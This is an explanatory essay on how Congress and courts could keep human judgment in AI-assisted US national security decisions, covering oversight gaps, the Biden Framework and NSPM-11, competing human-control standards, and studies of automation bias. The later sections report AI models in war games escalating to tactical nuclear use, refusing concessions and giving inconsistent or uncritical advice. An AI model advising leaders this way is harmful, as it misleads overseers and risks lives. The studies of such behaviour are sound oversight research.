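# How courts and Congress could keep human judgment in national security decisions made with AI

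## How AI enters national security decisions and who is meant to check them

National security decisions are a government's choices about war, intelligence and foreign threats. In the United States, the president makes the largest of them, and agencies that answer to the president make most of the rest. These agencies include the Department of Defense (which the present administration calls the Department of War), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. They now use artificial intelligence for much of their work. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on its current AI policy. Planners had reportedly already used Anthropic's model Claude to prepare combat operations against Venezuela and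 Iran, as Breaking Defense noted in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

Congress and the courts have several legal ways to require that people still make these decisions and answer for them. Congress can reserve a decision for a named official, or demand notice, records and tests. Judges can review what an agency did. These measures are meant to protect human judgment, meaning a person's own assessment of the facts, the law and the consequences before a decision. Formally approving a machine's output falls short of this, because an official can do it without exercising any judgment.

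### Three uses of AI

Some AI systems advise on policy by drafting intelligence assessments, laying out options in a crisis, or estimating how sanctions would affect a foreign economy. A senior official then decides what the country will do, and the law gives such officials wide freedom to choose whose advice they take.

Other AI supports decisions about particular people or targets, such as whether a traveller belongs on a list of suspected terrorists, whose messages to collect, or which building to bomb. These decision-support systems analyse, rank or recommend, while a person formally decides. Much more law governs these decisions because an identifiable person could lose a job, a visa, liberty or life. Constitutional rights, surveillance and immigration statutes, and the law of armed conflict may all apply, depending on who the person is and where they are.

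An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Department of Defense itself wrote the main rule it follows for these weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually call Directive 3000.09.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Suppose that software combines sensor feeds into a list of targets and an officer approves each one. The software counts as decision support because a person formally decided, even though it did most of the selecting. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues for treating such software as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) sees no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means. Sanctions also fall into more than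 one category, because whether to restrict a country's banks is a policy question, while naming one businessman is a decision about a person.

### From footage to order

An imagined case shows where AI enters national security decisions. The military suspects a man of leading a militant group and is considering an air strike on him.

Drones record thousands of hours of video, more than analysts can watch. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, described in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* how the Pentagon already runs computer-vision software over such footage to pick out threatening activity and, eventually, possible targets. Analysts look at what the software flags and may never see the footage it passes over.

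An analyst then writes up the man's movements and contacts. If a language model drafts the report, it affects which facts come first and how certain they sound. Officials classify the man as a known or suspected terrorist, perhaps with the help of a score. Planners use software to estimate how many civilians the strike would kill. The Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) singled out all three steps as needing special safeguards when AI is used.

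A lawyer reviews the file on a proposed strike, and a commander then formally approves it or sends it up the chain of command, in the gravest cases to the president. By then, software may have determined which footage people watched, how the target became a suspect and how many deaths the planners expect. The commander can still refuse but would need a reason for doubt, which the file may not contain. People also tend to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. If the weapon can select its own targets after launch, AI also makes a choice after the last human decision.

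A policy decision takes a shorter route, from raw reporting to an assessment to a few options for the president. An option that software left off the list is as invisible to the president as the unwatched footage.

### Who checks the executive

Congress writes the statutes under which the agencies act, sets their budgets and questions their officials. Its armed services and intelligence committees do most of this work and can receive classified material. Presidents must also send Congress certain reports, including one within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. But members depend on the executive for information about what it is doing. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) summarises a lecture in which Deeks stressed this weakness.

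AI adds to the gaps in congressional oversight. Legislators may not learn what made an AI-powered weapon fail, or whether intelligence officers used AI to produce a key report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Both parties also regard AI as key to competition with China, and members may have little interest in oversight. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, draws both points from Deeks's 2025 book.

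Federal courts can declare executive action unlawful and order it to stop, but only after someone brings a case. A person who does not know that an algorithm put him on a list is unlikely to bring one. When a case does arrive, judges usually show deference, giving weight to the executive's judgment in place of their own. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) does not have to wait for a lawsuit, because the government must seek its approval for certain surveillance, but it meets in secret.

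Agency lawyers see more than courts or Congress do, and they see it sooner. Before an operation happens, they advise on whether it is lawful, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gives agencies definitive readings of the Constitution and statutes. This advice has unusual influence over secret operations because lawsuits do less to shape them, as Deeks explains in *Losing public law values*, a Miller Center book excerpt. These lawyers work for the officials whose plans they review, which gives them access but limits their independence.

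Inspectors general work inside the agencies, where they audit programmes and investigate waste and wrongdoing, mostly after the event. They report to Congress and to the head of the agency. Their usefulness depends on staff and access. Privacy and civil liberties offices, which do related work in the same agencies, have historically lacked the access and resources they needed, according to Patel. Patel also described sweeping cuts to oversight staff in mid-2025.

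Classification limits what each overseer sees. Officials share secret information only with people who hold the right clearance and need it for their work. A committee may therefore know that a programme exists without knowing how often its software errs, and a lawyer may read the target file without seeing the data on which a contractor trained the system. The public sees least. After a drone strike kills civilians, outsiders often cannot tell whether the military or the CIA carried it out.

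AI may soon influence classification too. In October 2026 the Pentagon began a pilot programme that will use AI to manage it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Officials blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction". The software could help overseers by speeding up declassification, but it would leave them with less information if it erred towards secrecy.

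### The double black box

Deeks calls the combined problem the double black box. The outer box is government secrecy, and the inner one is the AI, whose users and even programmers generally cannot trace why it made a particular recommendation. An overseer who gets through the secrecy may therefore find a system that the agency's own officials cannot explain. Deeks worries that secrecy leads to sloppiness and groupthink even among well-meaning officials, and that AI makes the results harder to catch.

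What stands to suffer, on this account, is a set of public law values: legality, effectiveness, accountability and the giving of reasons.

A lawyer checking whether an operation is legal can ask a human planner what the planner considered. It is much harder to learn how an algorithm reached its output, and the lawyer may be unable to find out whether the training data included material that the government collected without a required warrant. Engineers also gain some power to shape the operation, because they decide what the system should prioritise, and they may know no law. Deeks's most concrete precedent, described in the Miller Center excerpt, is a case in which intelligence officials misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and so misdescribed them to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC). Those tools were simpler than AI and did not involve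 it. The case makes it plausible that officials will make similar errors with AI, but it doesn't show how often.

Plans are less effective when too few people can criticise them. In 1964 the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. If more legislators had known the truth, Congress would probably not have given President Johnson such open-ended authority to wage war. When a plan involves AI, even the officials who know about it may be poor critics. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert body that Congress created, interviewed numerous officials who admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. Officials have had time to learn since the commission closed in 2021, but AI systems have also become far more capable.

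Accountability means that someone identifiable answers for a mistake. A wrong identification might originate with the company that built the model, the contractor that adapted it, the agency that bought it or the analyst who relied on it, and each can blame the others. Deeks mentions that Volvo addressed the same problem by accepting responsibility in advance for crashes of its self-driving cars. Few organisations have done the same. If an official's only reason for a decision is that the model ranked one man first, nobody can test that reason, even if every document in the case is public.

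### The executive's own rules

Deeks wrote in 2025, in a line that Patel quotes, that only the executive had imposed substantive rules on its use of national security AI. The fullest set dates from 24 October 2024, when *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), which officials call NSM-25, directed agencies to adopt AI with safeguards for rights and safety. The accompanying White House Framework contained the detailed rules.

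The Framework contained nine prohibitions. Agencies could not use AI to profile or track people solely for exercising their legal rights, to suppress speech or access to a lawyer unlawfully, or to disadvantage anyone unlawfully for traits such as race or religion. They could not use it to infer emotions without a lawful reason, to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone, or to make the final determination of a person's immigration status. The last three dealt with military and intelligence decisions:

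- Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained, responsible staff.
- They could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning to the reader.
- They could not remove the human "in the loop", the person without whose approval a system cannot act, from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

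Only the nuclear rule was a flat ban. The other two allowed the use on conditions.

"High-impact" uses, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, were a tier below the prohibited ones. For these, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train operators, guard against automation bias and list the use in an annual inventory. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement for up to a year, and renew the waiver, after finding, for example, that the requirement would unacceptably impede critical operations.

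These rules are no longer in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The memorandum does not name the Framework, but the Framework was written to fulfil section 4.2 of NSM-25, and it is hard to see what "associated guidance" would cover if not that. Commentary from before June 2026, including Patel's review, is out of date in treating the old rules as still in force.

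| Subject | 2024 Framework | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech and surveillance | No unlawful suppression of speech; no tracking people solely for exercising their rights | No censorship of free speech, embedded ideological bias, or unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Nuclear decisions | Human stays in the loop | No specific rule |
| Casualty estimates | Rigorous testing and trained oversight | General duty to test AI systems |
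| Intelligence based solely on AI | Warning to readers | No specific rule |
| Responsibility | Agencies set clear human accountability | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable |
| Inventory of high-impact uses | Every year | No specific rule; reporting requirements left to a later policy |

Trump also set a 90-day deadline of 3 September 2026 for an updated Directive 3000.09, a policy on governing AI in national security systems, and a classified annex. It is unclear whether officials met it. No release has been reported in the news, though a classified annex could exist without the public knowing.

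Observers disagree about how much changed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, dismissed the new language on rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden-era policies, sees more continuity than change (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) even finds a turn towards caution. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Klare compares the memorandum with Trump's own hands-off orders of 2025, and Horowitz looks mainly at the principle of human responsibility, which survived. But the memorandum drops most of the specific limits in the 2024 list of prohibitions, including the nuclear one.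 Any statute on the same subject still applies.

A directive is easier to undo than a statute. A president can revoke a memorandum by signing another one. The Framework was even easier to change, because the National Security Council's Deputies Committee, a group of senior officials below cabinet rank, could alter it at a meeting. Repealing a statute takes a vote of both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto, so a statute also binds presidents who dislike it. In its fact sheet, the White House promised that agencies will "never" use AI to censor speech or to spy unlawfully on Americans. But the AI-specific ban on censorship rests on a document that the next president could withdraw on the first day in office, although the Constitution and existing surveillance laws would still apply.

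Directives and statutes also differ in how they can be enforced. Under their own terms, neither the Framework nor NSPM-11 creates any right enforceable in court, so a person harmed when an agency breaks them cannot sue on that ground. Congress can write such a right into a statute, though it often does not. Superiors can still discipline officials who ignore a directive, and the executive can revise directives faster than Congress legislates. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to put the main parts of the new memorandum into the annual defence and intelligence bills. In the same piece, Horowitz warns of growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules that Congress sets.

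## What the law could mean by human judgment

A law that requires human judgment has to describe it in words that an agency can follow and an inspector can check. The four main candidates would each forbid different things. The most familiar is a human in or on the loop. The Pentagon uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", many governments and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed "ultimate human responsibility".

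### A human in or on the loop

An in-the-loop rule requires a person to approve before a machine acts. An on-the-loop rule lets the machine act first, as long as somebody can watch and stop it. Neither rule specifies what the person must know or think.

DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should stop using the idea altogether, and raises four objections to it.

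The first is that the loop's boundary is arbitrary. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering and switching the system on, but only on the loop if it covers just speed and distance. The boundary is also unclear for the Air Force's planned "loyal wingman" drones, which will take commands from a pilot in another aircraft. Some would put that pilot in the loop, while Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of it.

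DiNapoli also objects that a person can be "in the loop" without meeting any standard of judgment. The term covers someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on as well as someone who investigates first. The operator of the Army's C-RAM gun, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, is in the loop but has only moments to authorise fire.

Focusing on the last operator also hides choices people made earlier. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, but nobody responsible for developing the system is known to have faced consequences.

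Finally, DiNapoli thinks the image of a loop misdescribes how people and machines work together. It suggests a single decision cycle with a person somewhere around it, but targeting involves many people and programs. This objection adds little to the other three. The *McCain* case is the most useful for legislators, even though it did not involve AI, because it shows how a rule about the final operator can fail to cover everyone else involved.

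A rule requiring a human in the loop would be easy to legislate and verify. Congress could write a one-sentence ban on any launch that a named person has not ordered, and an inspector could check compliance from a log. Such a rule works well for a single, momentous act such as a nuclear launch, where the decision is clearly defined. It works badly for routine targeting, because the log would look the same whether the officer had studied the target or barely glanced at it.

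### Appropriate levels of human judgment

This is the standard in Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense issued the original, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), and made only administrative changes to it in 2017. The first major update came in January 2023, according to Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the update added a flow chart and a working group, which made a vague review process usable without imposing major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the updated directive an inadequate response to the risks. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered another update, which could change the wording again.

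The central requirement of the 2023 text is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "target selection", but not "appropriate" or "judgment".

More specific supporting rules require a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. The Department of Defense thus forbids weapons that are untested or that commanders cannot direct, but it allows autonomous weapons and does not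 require a person to approve each target.

The sentence is about a weapon's design, so the weapon can comply even if its operator never exercises judgment. Other provisions require personnel to use these weapons "with appropriate care" and to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", again without defining "appropriate".

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities. Horowitz, then still at the Pentagon, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already covered them. More importantly for decision support, the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. DiNapoli describes three Army programs from a 2020 exercise: one compiled sensor data, another recognised threats and produced coordinates, and a third matched targets to weapons. Together they carried out much of the targeting process, but the directive did not govern them because none counted as a weapon system.

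### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into international talks on autonomous weapons in 2014, and governments have never agreed on a definition. DiNapoli compares four proposals from expert and humanitarian bodies, all but one of which require that a person be able to intervene. The United States has repeatedly rejected the standard, at times treating "control" as if it meant manual control.

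DiNapoli would drop the requirement to intervene. Under the article's baseline test, control is generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape" the system's outcomes.

How much a person needs to understand depends on their job. A soldier can fire a mortar without knowing Newton's laws, but the army would not issue a mortar whose developers did not know how it worked. DiNapoli imagines an analyst who asks an AI platform for ten priority targets and words the request carefully. If the developers do not understand how the platform produces its list, the analyst only appears to be in control. The developers do not have to be able to trace every calculation, because thorough testing can also provide understanding, much as Kepler accurately described how planets move decades before Newton explained why.

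People can shape outcomes when they design and test a system, when they operate it, and when they supervise it. If they have less control at one of these stages, they need more at another.

This test would forbid targeting software that nobody understands, including software outside any weapon, which would improve on the directive. But it would allow a well-tested weapon to fire with nobody supervising it. The International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for its absence when a weapon selects and attacks targets. DiNapoli also accepts control over the system as a whole, comparing it to microwaving popcorn, where nobody controls each kernel but anyone can stop the machine if the popcorn starts to burn. That kind of control would do little to protect a person whom the software has misidentified.

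The test leaves open how much understanding is enough and who must have it. DiNapoli defends this flexibility by comparing it to the "reasonable person" standard in negligence law. The comparison is weaker than it looks because judges and juries worked out what that standard requires over many public cases, while targeting decisions seldom reach a court.

### Ultimate human responsibility

Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) sets out a definition, "the ability of a human commander or operator to exercise informed human agency." The person must be able to understand the weapon's operational context; supervise, intervene in or end its use of force; and ensure that it complies with the law.

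The second part applies only "when appropriate given system design", which could defeat the requirement. If engineers build a missile that nobody can recall, the Pentagon can argue that intervention is not appropriate given the design. The more detailed design duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The bill would therefore forbid weapons without an off switch unless there is a good reason to omit one, but the Pentagon would decide which reasons are good. The bill also does not define "informed human agency".

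Its scope is uncertain too. The main duty covers any "artificial intelligence capability" of the department, which seems broad enough to include decision-support software, but the definition applies "with respect to a weapon system". "Use of force" means kinetic force, which excludes most cyber operations.

The committee's draft of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), borrows heavily from Kelly's bill. It combines ultimate human responsibility with the Pentagon's older standard, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The department would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This requirement is a bigger change than the new phrase about ultimate responsibility, because the central sentence of the Pentagon's directive only requires a design that allows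 people to exercise judgment. The draft is not law, and a vote to open debate on it failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

### Six conditions that an inspector could test

According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), none of the military AI bills that senators introduced in 2026 fully defines meaningful human control, though Senator Kelly's comes closest. The article raises the question of how much time, information and independence operators need. Congress could answer it by setting those requirements in law, and could also require that operators be competent, have the authority to refuse and give reasons for their decisions.

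- Time: the officer needs enough of it for each decision. A rule could set a minimum number of minutes per target, rising with the danger to civilians. Time stamps would reveal a rushed review, though they could not prove that anyone was reading.
- Information: the officer must see the evidence behind a recommendation, how old it is, what contradicts it and how often the software errs in similar conditions. In early tests of Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, the software correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. In snow its accuracy fell to 30%, and an officer working in snow needs that figure.
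- Competence: the officer must be able to recognise a bad target without the software's help. Kelly's bill would require regular tests of this skill. Trainers could also plant known errors in practice lists and count how many each officer catches.
- Independence: to counter automation bias, the officer needs a chance to form a separate view. An agency could have officers judge a sample of targets before they see the software's ranking, then check how often the ranking changes their minds.
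- Authority to refuse: the officer must be free to reject a target without a superior's permission or fear of punishment. Kelly's bill would protect operators who report unreliable systems, but it does not mention those who turn down targets. An officer who never refuses may have excellent lists or may be afraid to object. Planted errors would help to tell which.
- Reasons: the officer must record why a target is lawful and worth attacking, in terms that make sense without the software's score. Kelly's bill would preserve selection data, the system's "decision logic" and operators' actions. Those records could establish that an officer approved a target without explaining why.

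These conditions would slow targeting. If writing reasons takes three minutes per target, 50 targets would take two and a half hours. No operator could meet the conditions when a rocket is seconds from landing, so a statute would need an exception for close defence. The directive already exempts many supervised defensive weapons from senior review, as long as they engage only objects such as missiles.

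### Fifty targets in an hour

Suppose that software ranks 50 sites as enemy positions and an officer has an hour to review them. For each site the officer sees a location, an image, a score and an estimate of civilian deaths. The officer is well trained and can remove any site from the list. Each site's file takes ten minutes to read, so the officer has time to read six. The officer approves all 50, spending 72 seconds on each.

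The pace is plausible. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran, as Just Security notes. That is about 42 an hour, though presumably more than one officer shared the work.

The table compares this case with its reverse, in which the officer has a week but nobody has properly tested the software or understands how it ranks sites. The table lists meaningful human control twice because DiNapoli's test differs sharply from an older definition by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts who favour strict limits. ICRAC would require full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate on each target and a way to call off the attack quickly.

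| Standard | One hour, well-tested software | One week, untested software |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Allowed | Allowed |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Probably allowed; not covered if the software is separate from any weapon | Forbidden if the software is part of a weapon; otherwise not covered |
| Meaningful human control (DiNapoli) | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| Meaningful human control (ICRAC) | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
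| Ultimate human responsibility | Unclear | Probably forbidden, if better understanding is practicable |

The officer approves every strike in both cases, so a human is in the loop in both. Someone could object, following DiNapoli's point about boundaries, that the software made the real choice when it picked 50 sites out of thousands, which would put the officer outside the loop for that choice.

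Under the directive, the answer in the first case depends on what "appropriate" means. A commander might reasonably think 72 seconds is enough for tanks in an empty desert but far too little for houses in a city. If the software belongs to a weapon system, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous because a person still selects the targets. It is then exempt from the senior review but still subject to the rules on design and testing.

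Ultimate human responsibility is hard to apply in the first case. The officer can stop any strike, which satisfies one part of Kelly's definition. But the definition also requires that the officer be able to ensure each attack is lawful, including that it will not kill too many civilians relative to the military gain. Probably no one can ensure that in 72 seconds from an image and an estimate.

The two versions of meaningful human control give opposite answers in both columns. DiNapoli allows careful engineering to make up for a hurried officer, while ICRAC's definition requires the commander to deliberate. If Congress wrote "meaningful human control" into a statute without choosing a version, the Pentagon would choose. Either version alone would allow a case that should worry legislators, so the law would do better to require both tested software and time to think.

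### Policy advice has no single moment of approval

The standards fit advice to senior officials much less well. Suppose a foreign navy seizes an American cargo ship. One AI system condenses 400 intelligence reports into six pages, another drafts five responses, and an aide cuts them to three. The president considers these for two days and chooses sanctions. The six-page summary left out a quiet offer to negotiate, which several of the original reports supported, so neither the aide nor the president had a chance to consider it.

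A human is in this loop, since nothing happens until the president decides. The directive does not apply when no weapon is involved, and Kelly's definition helps little when there is no use of force to supervise or stop. DiNapoli limits the argument for meaningful human control to targeting, but the test can be extended to advice. The test would then be whether officials understood how the software chose what to leave out, and whether they could have changed that choice.

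The six conditions are more useful here if they apply to each person who passes work on, as well as to the president. When a decision takes days, time matters less, and information and independence matter more because the main danger is an omission that no later reader can detect. An agency could require the analyst who signs the summary to read a sample of the original reports and list the main views that the software left out. It could also have a second analyst draft options without AI, so that officials can compare them with the options drafted with it. The aide who cuts five options to three could record the reasons for dropping the other two.

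## Evidence on how people review AI advice

Requiring a person to review a machine's output helps only if people tend to catch its mistakes. Researchers have studied whether they do through aircraft-spotting tests, court records and war games. The 2026 air campaign against Iran showed how fast AI-assisted targeting can now be. Hardly any of the published evidence comes from serving officers using their own systems, so most of it is indirect.

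### Spotting enemy aircraft with an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, they played ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had a time limit of seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

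Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with some background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

The pattern is plausible, but the differences are modest, and switching was not always a mistake because the adviser was right about half the time. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of how often a skilled reviewer misses an error. It still gives drafters reason to be wary of requiring only "AI training". A short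 course could leave officers at the overconfident stage, so a statute would do better to require tests of how well they perform.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

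Both groups apparently rejected correct advice far more often, in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. This result is weaker than it looks because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. Kahn and colleagues describe it as limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with an AI adviser, would produce about 524 trials, and the analysis has 516, nearly all of them. If it does include rounds in which the AI agreed, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer may have counted as rejecting correct advice.

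The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it had not, while testing made little difference to the public. This supports giving reviewers the software's error rates.

It is less clear that military education made the cadets more careful. They took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, and they volunteered in return for a little course credit. They were also students at a screen, with no lives at stake. The test also could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the software did not flag it. Those errors may matter more in intelligence work, so a law should also require people to check a sample of what the software did not flag.

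Better software may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera of earlier experiments, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People presumably stop checking a system that is almost always right. Congress should therefore require agencies to keep testing their reviewers after the software improves, when planting known errors in practice lists would be most useful.

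### Laws that already rely on human oversight

Many governments have adopted human review as a safeguard without checking whether it works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen stress that officials remain free to overrule the algorithm. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement but don't define it precisely.

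Green then compared these policies with research on how officials use algorithms. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges made the opposite mistake with software that predicts whether a defendant will offend again. They often overrode its recommendations to release people before trial, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better, overriding many of an algorithm's errors.

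Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies also make flawed software look safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame onto junior staff. The evidence for this is strong in courts and policing, but it applies less directly to targeting, because an analyst can often compare a supposed missile launcher with a second image, while nobody can look up whether a defendant will offend again. The cadets' low error rate came from rounds that allowed this kind of check.

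Green proposes that agencies justify their use of an algorithm in writing, provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval before they start. Classified programmes cannot go through an open review, but their agencies can still be required to provide that evidence. Congress could refuse to treat human review as a safeguard until the agency has measured how many errors its reviewers catch. This would be stricter than any standard now in use, because none of them requires evidence that reviewers can catch errors.

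### War games and advice to leaders

Advice on policy is harder to evaluate because experts disagree about the right answer. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) therefore compared AI models with human experts. They gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and had three OpenAI models simulate teams facing the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. That number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Some of the differences were escalatory, such as greater use of an AI-enabled weapon.

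The models also wrote debates of "farcical harmony", and their choices did not change significantly even when the instructions described every player as a pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath". An agency that used such a model in place of dissenting advisers would have heard little dissent. These results are dated, since OpenAI has replaced all three models several times. But the comparison with humans is still valuable because the newer studies lack one.

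In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Over 21 games, the models chose repeatedly from a list of options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons (the smaller kind meant for the battlefield) in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

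GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, an agency that tested the model only without deadlines would have greatly underestimated how often it used these weapons under time pressure.

A larger test produced much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios. It varied the country and wording and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Almost all of those answers were threats, and no model chose to use the weapons in as many as 2% of answers. The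 gap between the studies is smaller than it seems, because Payne counted whole games, each with many chances to escalate against an opponent, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers to multiple-choice questions.

The inconsistency of the answers is more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on them. All five attempts agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. The answers also varied by country, with nuclear options making up 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real differences in strategy. A difference between languages is harder to defend. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, nine models decided the last round of a fictional conflict. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the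 experiment, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

An official who sees one answer cannot tell that a second attempt might have produced a different one. A statute on policy advice could require staff to repeat important questions, changing the wording and time pressure, and to show the official how much the answers varied. Staff should also ask for options outside the given list. In a smaller test, Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed choices. Of 24 answers on arms control, 14 rejected them, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

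None of these experiments shows that a president would follow a model's advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants chose how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with no one. Neither kind of advice changed what the 572 people in the final sample did with the money. People may hold on to their own values more firmly than to their guesses about an unfamiliar aircraft. Crisis decisions involve both, since a president has views about war but depends on others for the facts. The case for checking AI-written summaries of the facts is therefore stronger than the case for restricting AI-written recommendations.

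### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Palantir's Maven platform, which combines imagery with other intelligence and helps staff find targets and send them to commanders. Claude reportedly ran inside Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools".

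The speed is better documented than the quality of the decisions. According to Just Security, the reported figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours was ten times what the military could process before Maven. In a sworn declaration in June 2026, made in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer stated that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped deliver "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". If those were the first four days of the war, the pace fell by about two-thirds after the first day. A third figure, 17,000 targets in 40 days, is attributed to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, but is unconfirmed.

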